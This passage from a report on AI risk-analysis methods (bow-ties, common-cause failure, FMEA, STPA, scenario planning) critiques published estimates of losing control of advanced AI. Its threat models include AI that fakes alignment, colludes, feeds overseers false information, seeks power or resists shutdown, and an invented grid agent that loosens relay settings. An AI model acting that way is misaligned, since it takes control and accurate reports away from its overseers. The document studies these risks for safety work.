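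A model like Carlsmith's estimates the probability that a series of steps ends in catastrophe, but it doesn't track when anything happens. An entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy tested whether this omission matters. The essay modeled whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to the alignment problem or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war would come first. In its model, the AI catastrophe never happens if researchers solve alignment first.

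The essay took its probabilities and dates from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. Their median date was in the mid-2050s for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so a model that uses only the medians always has the solution arriving a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. Running thousands of simulations with dates drawn from the answers, while keeping the same probabilities for the steps, lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

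This is a smaller change than the one Carlsmith got by varying the premises, and the new structure has problems. It assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the solution removes the risk completely. Some of the probability taken from the catastrophe estimate also moved to other disasters, so the total risk fell by less than a third. And some respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the chance of catastrophe, so the model may count it twice.

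## What happens to the estimate when safeguards fail together?

A fault tree leaves out what happens after the top event. A bow-tie diagram includes it, with the top event in the middle, threats fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. On each line the analyst marks the barriers, which are safeguards that stop a threat from causing the event or limit the harm afterwards. The method dates from around 1979, and the oil company Shell was using it by the early 1990s.

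The grid company could put "relays cannot isolate a fault" at the centre:

| Side | Line | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI agent loosens the relay settings | Engineer's approval; one-day delay |
| Threat | Hackers switch the relays off | Separate network; alarms |
| Consequence | Fault destroys transformers | Operators cut off the line by hand; spare transformers |
| Consequence | People die in the heat | Backup generators in hospitals; cooling centres |

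Many companies use the diagram without numbers, to look for lines with too few barriers. An analyst who wants an estimate multiplies along each line:

P(threat gets through) = P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

Here too, each probability must assume that the earlier barriers have failed.

### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes his model, the holes in each slice open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* applies the same model to AI. According to the report, all current safeguards are flawed, but layers of them should give much stronger protection.

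How much protection extra barriers add depends on whether they tend to fail against the same threats. Three barriers that each fail half the time let through 12.5% of threats (0.5³) if they fail independently, but 50% if they always fail together. In the latter case, two of the barriers add no protection. In an intermediate case, where the second barrier fails 70% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 80% of the time when the first two have, 28% of threats get through (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8).

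Wrongly assuming that barriers fail independently matters even more when the barriers are good. Three barriers that each fail once in 100 times let through one threat in a million if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they always fail together.

Reason also distinguished active failures, such as an engineer approving a dangerous change, from latent ones, such as a poor management decision made years earlier. A latent failure can put a hole in several slices at once. If the grid company cuts its night shift to one engineer, three barriers that the diagram shows as separate all depend on the same tired person, who approves changes too quickly, misses alarms and has no time to cut off lines by hand.

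When safeguards fail together from a shared cause, nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator warns that common causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems, and gives Three Mile Island as an example. In its guidance, the regulator also expects a risk model to be detailed enough to represent the major dependencies correctly.

### Separate programs, same mistakes

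In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. Most versions were very reliable. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 of a million tests, about ten times as often as expected if the versions had failed independently, and eight failed together in two of the tests. Some of the students had misunderstood the same points of geometry.

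*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected, even though the programs came from different companies' models and used three programming languages. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting didn't correct the most common mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

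*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which summarises the results, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards against catastrophe, because it concerns writing programs. But many plans for AI safety rely on one AI to check another, and it would be optimistic to assume that their errors are unrelated.

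### A bow-tie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses a bow-tie to estimate the probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The bow-tie has six threats, each with two or three barriers. The first three columns below give the preprint's main figures. The last two are calculated from those figures, first for barriers that fail independently, as the preprint assumes, and then for barriers that fail together as often as their individual rates allow.

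| Threat | Starting probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Gets through if barriers are independent | Gets through if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| AI seeks power | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| AI pretends to share human goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| People can no longer correct its values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
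| Shutdown mechanisms fail | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The right side of the diagram shows six consequences: collapse of infrastructure, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent adoption of non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and a cascade of global failures. Each is rated from 7 to 10 for severity and has its own barriers.

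The preprint gives each probability a triangular distribution, defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For the first barrier in the table, confining the AI, these are 50%, 60% and 70%. In each of 1,000 runs, the simulation draws a new value for every input, multiplies the values along each path and adds the six results. The median total is 12.8%, and 90% of the totals fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

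The inputs come from published opinions about AI, and some numbers are only loosely connected to their sources. For example, the 18% for power-seeking draws partly on Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives to build such systems, which is a different claim. According to the appendix, many other figures are inferences with no direct quote to support them. The preprint presents its agreement with expert estimates as reassuring, but it took its inputs from some of the same experts, including Carlsmith.

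### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval is narrow mainly because of how the simulation draws its numbers, though the preprint treats the narrowness as a sign of consistency. In any one run, some of the 23 inputs on the left side of the diagram come out high and others low, so they largely cancel out. A rough calculation from the appendix, assuming independent draws, gives an interval of about 11% to 15%, close to the published one. Running the simulation a million times would not reduce the uncertainty in the inputs.

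High and low values cancel out only if the errors behind them are unrelated. An expert who is too relaxed about AI improving itself is probably also too relaxed about AI seeking power. Some barriers appear on more than one path, so 11 different barriers fill 17 places. For instance, "scalable alignment techniques" guard against three threats, with the same range of failure rates each time. Because the simulation draws a rate separately for each place, these techniques can fail 37% of the time against one threat and 53% against another in a single run. Nuclear analysts deal with this problem by recognising that estimates based on the same information are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

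At the opposite extreme, all the inputs move together, so a run with a high value for one has an equally high value for all the others. The 90% interval then runs from about 6% to 23%. The total is 4% with every input at its lowest value and 30% with every input at its highest.

The preprint's sensitivity test supports this. Moving only the six starting probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values raises the result from 8.2% to 17.9%. That range is three times as wide as the 90% interval, even though the barriers stay fixed.

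Varying the inputs together mostly changes how uncertain the estimate is, but the estimate itself rises if the barriers tend to fail together. The chance that all the barriers on a path fail can't exceed the chance that the most reliable one fails, so the limit for self-improving AI is 15% × 40%, or 6%. At these limits, the total across all six threats triples to about 38% with the same inputs. This is an extreme case, but so is complete independence, and the published interval covers only results close to the independent one.

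The preprint states that it assumes barriers fail independently, and warns that they could fail together. Its simulation doesn't include joint failures, so the slightly longer upper tail of the results can't show how likely they are, although the preprint interprets the tail as a sign of such failures. Multiplying uncertain numbers tends to produce a longer upper tail anyway.

Another assumption may make the total too high. The preprint adds the probabilities of the six paths as if no two could happen in the same future, but one AI could seek power, hide its goals and resist shutdown. Treating the paths as independent would lower the total slightly, to 11.8%, and it would fall further if the paths tended to happen together.

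### What the severity score measures

The preprint also reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people lose control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. Its formula doesn't support that reading:

score = sum of P(loss of control) × P(barriers fail) × severity

The published score of 1.85 is a sum over six consequences. It is low mainly because the formula multiplies by the probability of losing control, which is 12.8% in the model. Without that factor, the appendix's figures add up to about 14, and 12.8% of 14 is about 1.8. A score for what happens after people lose control would therefore be about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds six severities together.

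The score's uncertainty range is also odd. It runs from 1.75 to 1.96, about 6% either side of the median, although the probability in the formula varies by about 12%. The simulation may have held that probability fixed.

In the model, barriers stop each of the six consequences between 61% and 78% of the time. If the consequences are independent, at least one gets through in about 85% of cases in which people lose control. If they overlap as much as possible, at least one still gets through in 39% of cases. Marginalisation or extinction, one of the six, gets through 23% of the time. So the claim about mitigation may hold for each consequence separately, but it doesn't follow that people would usually avoid serious harm after losing control.

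### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

To do better than assume independence, analysts need to know which safeguards have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first posted in October 2025, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's answers and training rewards the better ones;
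- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI does the rating, following written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI;
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which developers find and adjust patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
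- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

They then asked whether each technique has a real chance of failing under seven conditions. "Yes" means that it does:

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
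|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AIs collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
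| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lessons from safety training carry over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer is "yes" in 27 of the 49 cells and unclear in three. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and both share every weakness of RLHF. A company that used all three would have three safeguards that fail under nearly the same conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky, and that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions.

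Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they definitely share is the last one. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used debate, and debate may be hard to combine with the usual way of training models. Scientist AI and amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both reduce performance or require human effort to such a degree that companies may not use them.

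Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They chose the techniques and conditions themselves, filled in the table by argument, and left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which might fail under quite different conditions. A "yes" in the table can mean a small chance of failure or a near certainty, so the table can't be used to get the probabilities needed for a bow-tie. Their text is also inconsistent with the table in places. The text says amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, where the table has "no", and it counts very capable AI as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark.

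Even a rough table can show where multiplying is unsafe. The largest path in the preprint's bow-tie is an AI that pretends to share human goals. The barriers on this path are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and alignment techniques in general. Dung and Mai list early deception as a weakness of four of their seven techniques, including the one that works on a model's internals. If all three barriers share that weakness, the 2.7% for this path is too low, and the true figure could be as high as 9% with the same inputs.

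## What do failure-mode analysis and system-theoretic analysis look for?

Fault trees and bow-ties start from an unwanted event chosen in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process, and analysts work out how each could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts search for unsafe commands and missing information, so the method can also cover accidents in which every part works.

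### FMEA, step by step

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Analysts list what each part or step is supposed to do.
2. They list the ways it could fail to do that, called failure modes.
3. They look for the causes of each failure mode.
4. They work out its effects, both locally and on the whole system.
5. They score it for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice).
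6. They propose actions to reduce the risk.

The scores usually run from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose the AI company that supplies the grid agent uses FMEA on training and deploying it. Four of the rows might look like this, with invented scores:

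| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Few records from heatwaves | Records come from mild years | Agent underestimates demand on hot days; short blackouts | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Train model | Agent learns to avoid interruptions at any cost | Training penalises interruptions but not damage | Agent loosens relay settings; long blackout kills hundreds | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
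| Deploy model | Agent responds slowly | Servers are too small | Staff do some of its work by hand | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Monitor model | Forecasts gradually get worse | Nobody compares them with actual demand | Grid company buys more power than it needs | 3 | 7 | 8 | 168 |

The failure that could kill hundreds of people has the lowest RPN of the four. It comes just below slow responses, which only make extra work for staff, and far below wasted electricity.

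This happens because the three scores count equally, even though they are only ranks, like the categories on a risk matrix. Small differences of opinion also matter too much. If the team gave the blackout a 4 for detection instead of a 3, its RPN would rise to 80, above that of the slow responses. Ties are common because the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

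### How industry has responded

Engineers have long known about this flaw. Quality Digest (2020) gives the example of two manufacturing faults that both score 240. One can kill a customer, although the factory catches most of the defective products. The other is a minor annoyance that the factory almost never catches. The older rules required companies to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, so a careful company would not have ignored the blackout.

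A manual from AIAG (2008), a North American car industry group, suggested that companies should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. AIAG's later handbook, written with the German car industry, replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables (AIAG 2019; VDA QMC 2023). The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

Some AI researchers have changed the formula instead. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to decide which AI agent failures people should deal with first. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, and leaves out detection. A person reviews any failure at severity level 1 or 2, the two worst levels in the military standard the paper draws on.

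Ranking failures by severity first keeps a company from fixing slow servers before it addresses the risk of a deadly blackout. This helps less when comparing catastrophes, because they would all score 10 for severity, just as they would all fall in the last column of a risk matrix.

### How far FMEA reaches in machine learning

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, offer a partly completed FMEA form for machine learning in *The ML FMEA*. They divide machine learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after launch, and list typical failures and remedies for each. One entry covers tests on unrepresentative data, which can make a model look more reliable than it is. Another covers a model that keeps learning after launch and learns something wrong, and the suggested remedy is to switch that learning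 off.

The form keeps the risk priority number (RPN), and the team left a worked demonstration for later. They noticed that the failures fell into three groups: data problems, model limitations, and deployment problems. These groups make a sensible checklist for a self-driving truck, but none of them obviously covers a model that behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

Touzet and colleagues show that an FMEA table can include such a model. In their example, the part that fails is the method for making the AI behave as intended, and the failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which the AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. The cause is training that rewards answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the AI takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the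 chance of detection as extremely low.

FMEA can list catastrophe as an effect, but the "effect" cell then has to contain nearly everything that a story like AI 2027 describes. The detection score also depends on whether the AI could fool the tests, which people disagree about. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2, a team that trusts its tests might enter 3 for detection and get an RPN of 60. A team that thinks the AI could fool the tests would enter 10 and get 200.

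Both methods may also be hard to apply in practice. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) introduced FMEA and STPA to 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They liked having a fixed series of steps, but one researcher pointed out that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries inside it, so there is no obvious list of parts to go through. Others doubted that either method would suit a system with many uses, such as a language model. These were first impressions, since the interviewees had not yet tried the methods at work.

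### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the older methods have a more basic problem. She argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees, bow-ties, standard probabilistic risk assessment and HAZOP all rest on incomplete assumptions about why accidents happen. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a group review of how conditions in a plant could depart from the design, such as "no flow" in a pipe.

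According to Leveson, these methods assume that accidents begin when a part fails, a person makes an error, or conditions deviate in a way that leads to a failure. But software doesn't wear out, and it usually causes an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, which trapped the gas inside. With no display showing how fast the temperature was rising, the operators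 thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The reactor burst even though all the protective devices had worked as designed.

### STPA on the grid agent

Leveson developed STPA for accidents like this one. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which a person or machine gives commands, receives information about the results, and acts on its model of what is happening. Here are the four steps for the grid agent.

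In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. In this example, the loss is the death of people in a blackout, and the hazard is a grid whose relays will not isolate a fault.

The analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the engineer, the engineer can approve changes or suspend the agent's access, and the agent sets the relays. The relays report to the agent, and the agent sends the engineer a one-line notice of each change.

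**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the command to suspend the agent's access to the relays, they might write:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | Engineer leaves the agent's access in place while it loosens settings |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | Engineer suspends access during a storm, when nobody is free to adjust relays by hand |
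| It comes at the wrong time | Engineer suspends access after a fault has begun to spread |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Company restores access the next morning, before anyone knows why the agent loosened the settings |

The analysts then write **loss scenarios**, which explain why each of these might happen. In the first row, the notices describe the changes as routine maintenance, so the engineer believes the equipment is still protected. Each notice covers one change, so nobody sees the combined effect on forty substations. The engineer might also need permission from a manager who is asleep, or the command might not take effect.

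STPA's explanation includes details that the blackout record left out, such as the engineer working alone. People die even though the agent follows its instructions, the engineer follows the procedure, and the relays operate according to their settings.

### Both methods on the same system

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used FMEA and STPA on an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They then did separate analyses of how the training data is prepared, how the model is combined with filters in a product, and how a filmmaker uses the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

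Across the three, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA coincidentally produced 47 unsafe control actions. Neither list was meant to be complete. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the system less useful. The team had not seen anyone discuss this problem before.

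STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the ethics staff might deliver their filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. An analyst checking each filter in an FMEA could easily miss this, because each filter might work as specified.

The harms in this study were social and ethical, not catastrophic. One person led all six analyses, so the study can't show whether another analyst would have produced similar lists. Rismani and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how the analyst sets the scope.

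### Applying STPA to loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to use STPA on this problem. (Steve Barrett is not the Barrett who co-wrote the ASI-PATH fault tree.) STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. Barrett and colleagues wanted a common way to discuss loss of control and a set of prompts for people who run AI systems.

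They started with a simple control loop, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. They went through each part of the loop and considered how features of advanced AI could make it fail. The result was a table of just over 20 rows, including these, in simplified form:

| Part of the loop | How control could fail | Feature of AI behind it |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | They don't restrict the AI because they have come to depend on it | Its high value |
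| People's beliefs | They think the AI is under control, but it only appears to comply | Deception |
| The AI's response | It obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals | Agency and awareness of its situation |
| Information coming back | The AI gives false information about what it is doing | Deception |

Someone running an AI system can use the table to look for possible causes of a failed command, and a regulator can use it to see which parts of the loop a feature such as deception could damage.

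The accompanying text also covers slower failures. For example, a government might relax a safeguard because there have been no accidents, when it has only been lucky.

As a test, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of the messages and adjust the agent's instructions. Some of the scenarios are mundane, such as staff miscalculating the agent's error rate or taking too long to add new code words. In a stranger one, the agent finds better signs of a plot than the words on the staff's list and begins to rely on those signs instead. When staff notice that it is ignoring listed words, they force it to use them again, which makes it more likely to miss a plot. A list of component failures would probably omit this case, because the accident comes from people correcting what looks like a fault.

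The team found their framework straightforward to apply, but they had designed it themselves and the example was hypothetical. They covered only the period when a system is in use, and left out interacting AI agents, AI that improves itself, and people who deliberately undermine control, which excludes much of what AI 2027 describes. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI as capable as people or more so. They suggest that if such an AI proved impossible to control, trying to draw a control structure for it might at least show designers that they should not build it.

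They also report that Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI system and found causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The comparison Leveson considers most useful comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified HAZOP team reviewed its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and the review had missed one of the contributing causes, the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another unit stopped. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then studied the same system, using only information from before the plant opened. With less than half the people and less than half the time, it identified the causes of the fire.

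The result is impressive, but it comes from a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP had found the important flaws, to see whether STPA missed any. Leveson is also judging her own method. She concedes that there have been very few scientific comparisons, and she calls HAZOP a "very powerful" technique, partly because it covers deviations as well as failures.

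People who use the older methods can reply that their diagrams can include more than broken parts. The fault tree of the blackout includes an engineer approving a change, ASI-PATH allows for review boards that fail to stop a project, and Rasmussen's reactor study covered human error. Leveson seems right that the older methods tend to direct analysts' attention towards failures, but analysts can usually add an unsafe command to a fault tree once somebody has thought of it.

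Touzet and colleagues, writing a few months before Leveson's article appeared, treat STPA as one useful method among several. They want analysts to describe scenarios in a form they can quantify, partly to see where AI adds most to the danger, but STPA doesn't provide the numbers.

### The same questions, but no ranking

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose agents write code for its own systems. They rejected fault trees and bow-ties partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear starting event. They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on how individual parts fail.

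One unsafe control action they identify is a shutdown command that comes too late because staff need approval or a warning is delayed. Using one of the related methods, they also found that AI companies' published policies name somebody who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can cut it back. A company may have somebody who can cut it back without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements for others to inspect. They used a language model to suggest candidate loss scenarios for their STPA, and they warn that this may have skewed the selection.

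The team also declined to rank the hazards. Estimating likelihood and severity would require data that AI companies do not publish, such as how often particular problems occur, and the team thought that estimates made without such data would look more reliable than they were.

The refusal suits the method, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by probability and severity. Analysts who use STPA must consider whether each command could be missing, harmful, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time, which probably helps them overlook fewer accidents. But an official with one STPA report on the blackout and another on an AI-assisted pandemic would have two long lists of fixes and no way to tell which list to fund first.

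## How has scenario planning been adapted to advanced AI?

Scenario planning can help an official who can't rank two dangers look for a policy that helps with both. Planners describe several different futures and test each strategy against all of them, instead of relying on one forecast. They usually write up each future as a story, but they design the stories as a set, using the same dimensions for each. These dimensions are the uncertain features of the world that matter most to the decision. Unlike a risk estimate, the set normally contains no probabilities.

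The research group Convergence Analysis uses scenario planning to study existential risk from AI, and recommends the method because AI is unusually hard to forecast. Experts' survey answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress, the combined forecasts narrowly beat chance.

### Two axes, four futures

A common version uses two uncertainties with two extremes each. Suppose a government is preparing for the AI of 2035, and decides that the biggest unknowns are how fast AI improves and who has access to the best systems. Planners could then test three policies in four futures, here with invented verdicts:

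| Future | Inspect the leading AI companies | Begin a ten-year safety research programme | Practise running grids and hospitals without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, few companies | Works | Works | Helps |
| Slow progress, open to anyone | Too many developers to inspect | Works | Helps |
| Fast progress, few companies | Works | Too late | Helps |
| Fast progress, open to anyone | Too many developers to inspect | Too late | Helps |

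The drills are the only one of the three policies that helps in every future, though they wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. A government that had read only AI 2027, in which progress is fast and few companies matter, might have funded inspections alone.

Two axes leave out a great deal, such as whether countries cooperate. Adding dimensions quickly produces too many futures to think through, and Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit at four to six dimensions. It cites Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly considered one variable at a time. That can miss interactions between variables. For example, AGI in twenty years may seem safer than AGI in five, but if AI proves easy to align, people might prefer it sooner.

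### Striking out contradictions

General morphological analysis can handle more dimensions. Analysts give each dimension several values, compare the values in pairs, and strike out any pair that could not occur together. The government might use these four dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress | Stalls; continues; accelerates |
| Access to the best AI | One company; a few companies; anyone |
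| Oversight of AI agents | People approve every action; people check samples; other AIs check |
| International relations | Binding treaty; informal rules; arms race |

Each future takes one value from every row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 futures. But the four dimensions form only six pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so the analysts have 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of values to check.

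The analysts might decide that people can't approve every action if progress accelerates, because the AI would act too quickly. This rules out nine futures, one for each combination of access and international relations. They might also decide that no treaty could bind anyone if everybody can run the best AI, which rules out nine more. One future contains both contradictions, so these two decisions remove 17 of the 81 futures and leave 64. The analysts continue ruling out contradictions and then choose a few futures that differ widely.

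The saving grows with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions of three values give 59,049 futures but only 405 pairs.

Each deletion is still a judgement. If a treaty could work by restricting the sale of chips, the analysts have wrongly discarded a ninth of the possible futures. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that arise only when three values occur together.

### Fifteen million futures

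Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method on a much larger scale. They used 14 dimensions in three groups:

- six about the technology, including its capability, how widely it spreads and when it arrives;
- three about its social setting and dangers, including competition between countries and companies;
- five about control, including safety techniques, governance and who develops the AI.

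Each dimension has three or four values, which allows 15,116,544 futures. (The text gives the number of values as 47, but the results table and this total both fit 46.)

The team recruited people from universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence organisations, and online forums. They received 79 surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much it would affect stability and security. The impact questions required more speculation, which may explain why fewer of those surveys were returned.

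On a scale up to 100, respondents gave the highest impact scores to a very fast takeoff (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). Ideal corporate safety standards (12) and international cooperation (13) scored near the bottom. Respondents rated the US or Europe leading development as most likely (78), and they gave failures of goal alignment a likelihood score of 74. They thought it much less likely that AI would remain about as capable as it was then (27) or that one individual would develop the first advanced system (31).

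These likelihood scores are not probabilities. The three possible timelines scored 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151, even though advanced AI can't arrive both within 20 years and more than 40 years from now. The respondents' worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, described the exercise as a ranking and not a prediction, although its rating scale also included percentages.

Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of values by averaging their likelihoods. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so the pair scored 53. If these were probabilities, the pair could not score more than 51, so averaging them produces the conjunction fallacy.

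A computer program then grouped pairs with similar scores. The researchers choose how many groups such a program makes, and they settled on four, which they developed into scenarios:

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low | Moderate | Networks of simpler AIs | Human-level or above |
| Access | Decentralised | Several leading institutions | Several leading institutions | One group |
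| Competition | Countries turn inward | Monopolies | Monopolies | Arms race |
| Arrival | Over 40 years | 20–40 years | 20–40 years | Under 20 years |
| Main danger | Misuse | Society can't adapt fast enough | Misaligned goals | Power-seeking AI |

The table shows where two futures differ, which is rarely as clear when stories are written separately. For example, Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks have the same access, competition and timeline, so a planner comparing them can focus on the kind of AI and the danger it poses.

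But the program grouped values because their scores were similar, which doesn't mean they are likely to occur together. In the Accelerating Change scenario, for instance, safety standards improve despite fierce international competition. Kilian and colleagues admit that some of these combinations are less intuitive, but see them as a way to find scenarios other people have missed.

The check for contradictions should have caught any impossible combinations. The team gives a value matched with itself as an example of a pair they removed. They kept 1,120 pairs, although 46 values can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions, so they seem unlikely to have removed many real contradictions.

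Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts whose answers went into them. Those experts thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports that by early 2026 prediction markets put the arrival of AGI in the 2030s.

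### What counts as success?

To test a strategy, planners also need to know what it is supposed to prevent. Convergence Analysis uses threat models for this, meaning accounts of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It admits that these models are hard to specify.

It isn't clear which threats are both plausible and existential. A huge cyberattack would be terrible, but it wouldn't by itself end humanity's future. Planners still need to consider such events, because these may change the existential risk indirectly. AI-generated misinformation could weaken society's response to other threats, while a serious accident could alarm governments into acting. A strategy that minimises existential risk from AI might not be the best overall, since AI could help people deal with other existential risks.

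The group therefore suggests that planners also work from "theories of victory", which describe how people could avoid an existential catastrophe. It is easier to design a strategy that aims at one good outcome than one that has to avoid many bad ones. A good theory should also keep reducing the risk over time. Holding it at 1% a year sounds like a success, but over a century it adds up to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

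### Government scenarios for 2030

The British government has used both procedures. In 2023, its Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties. Combining two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

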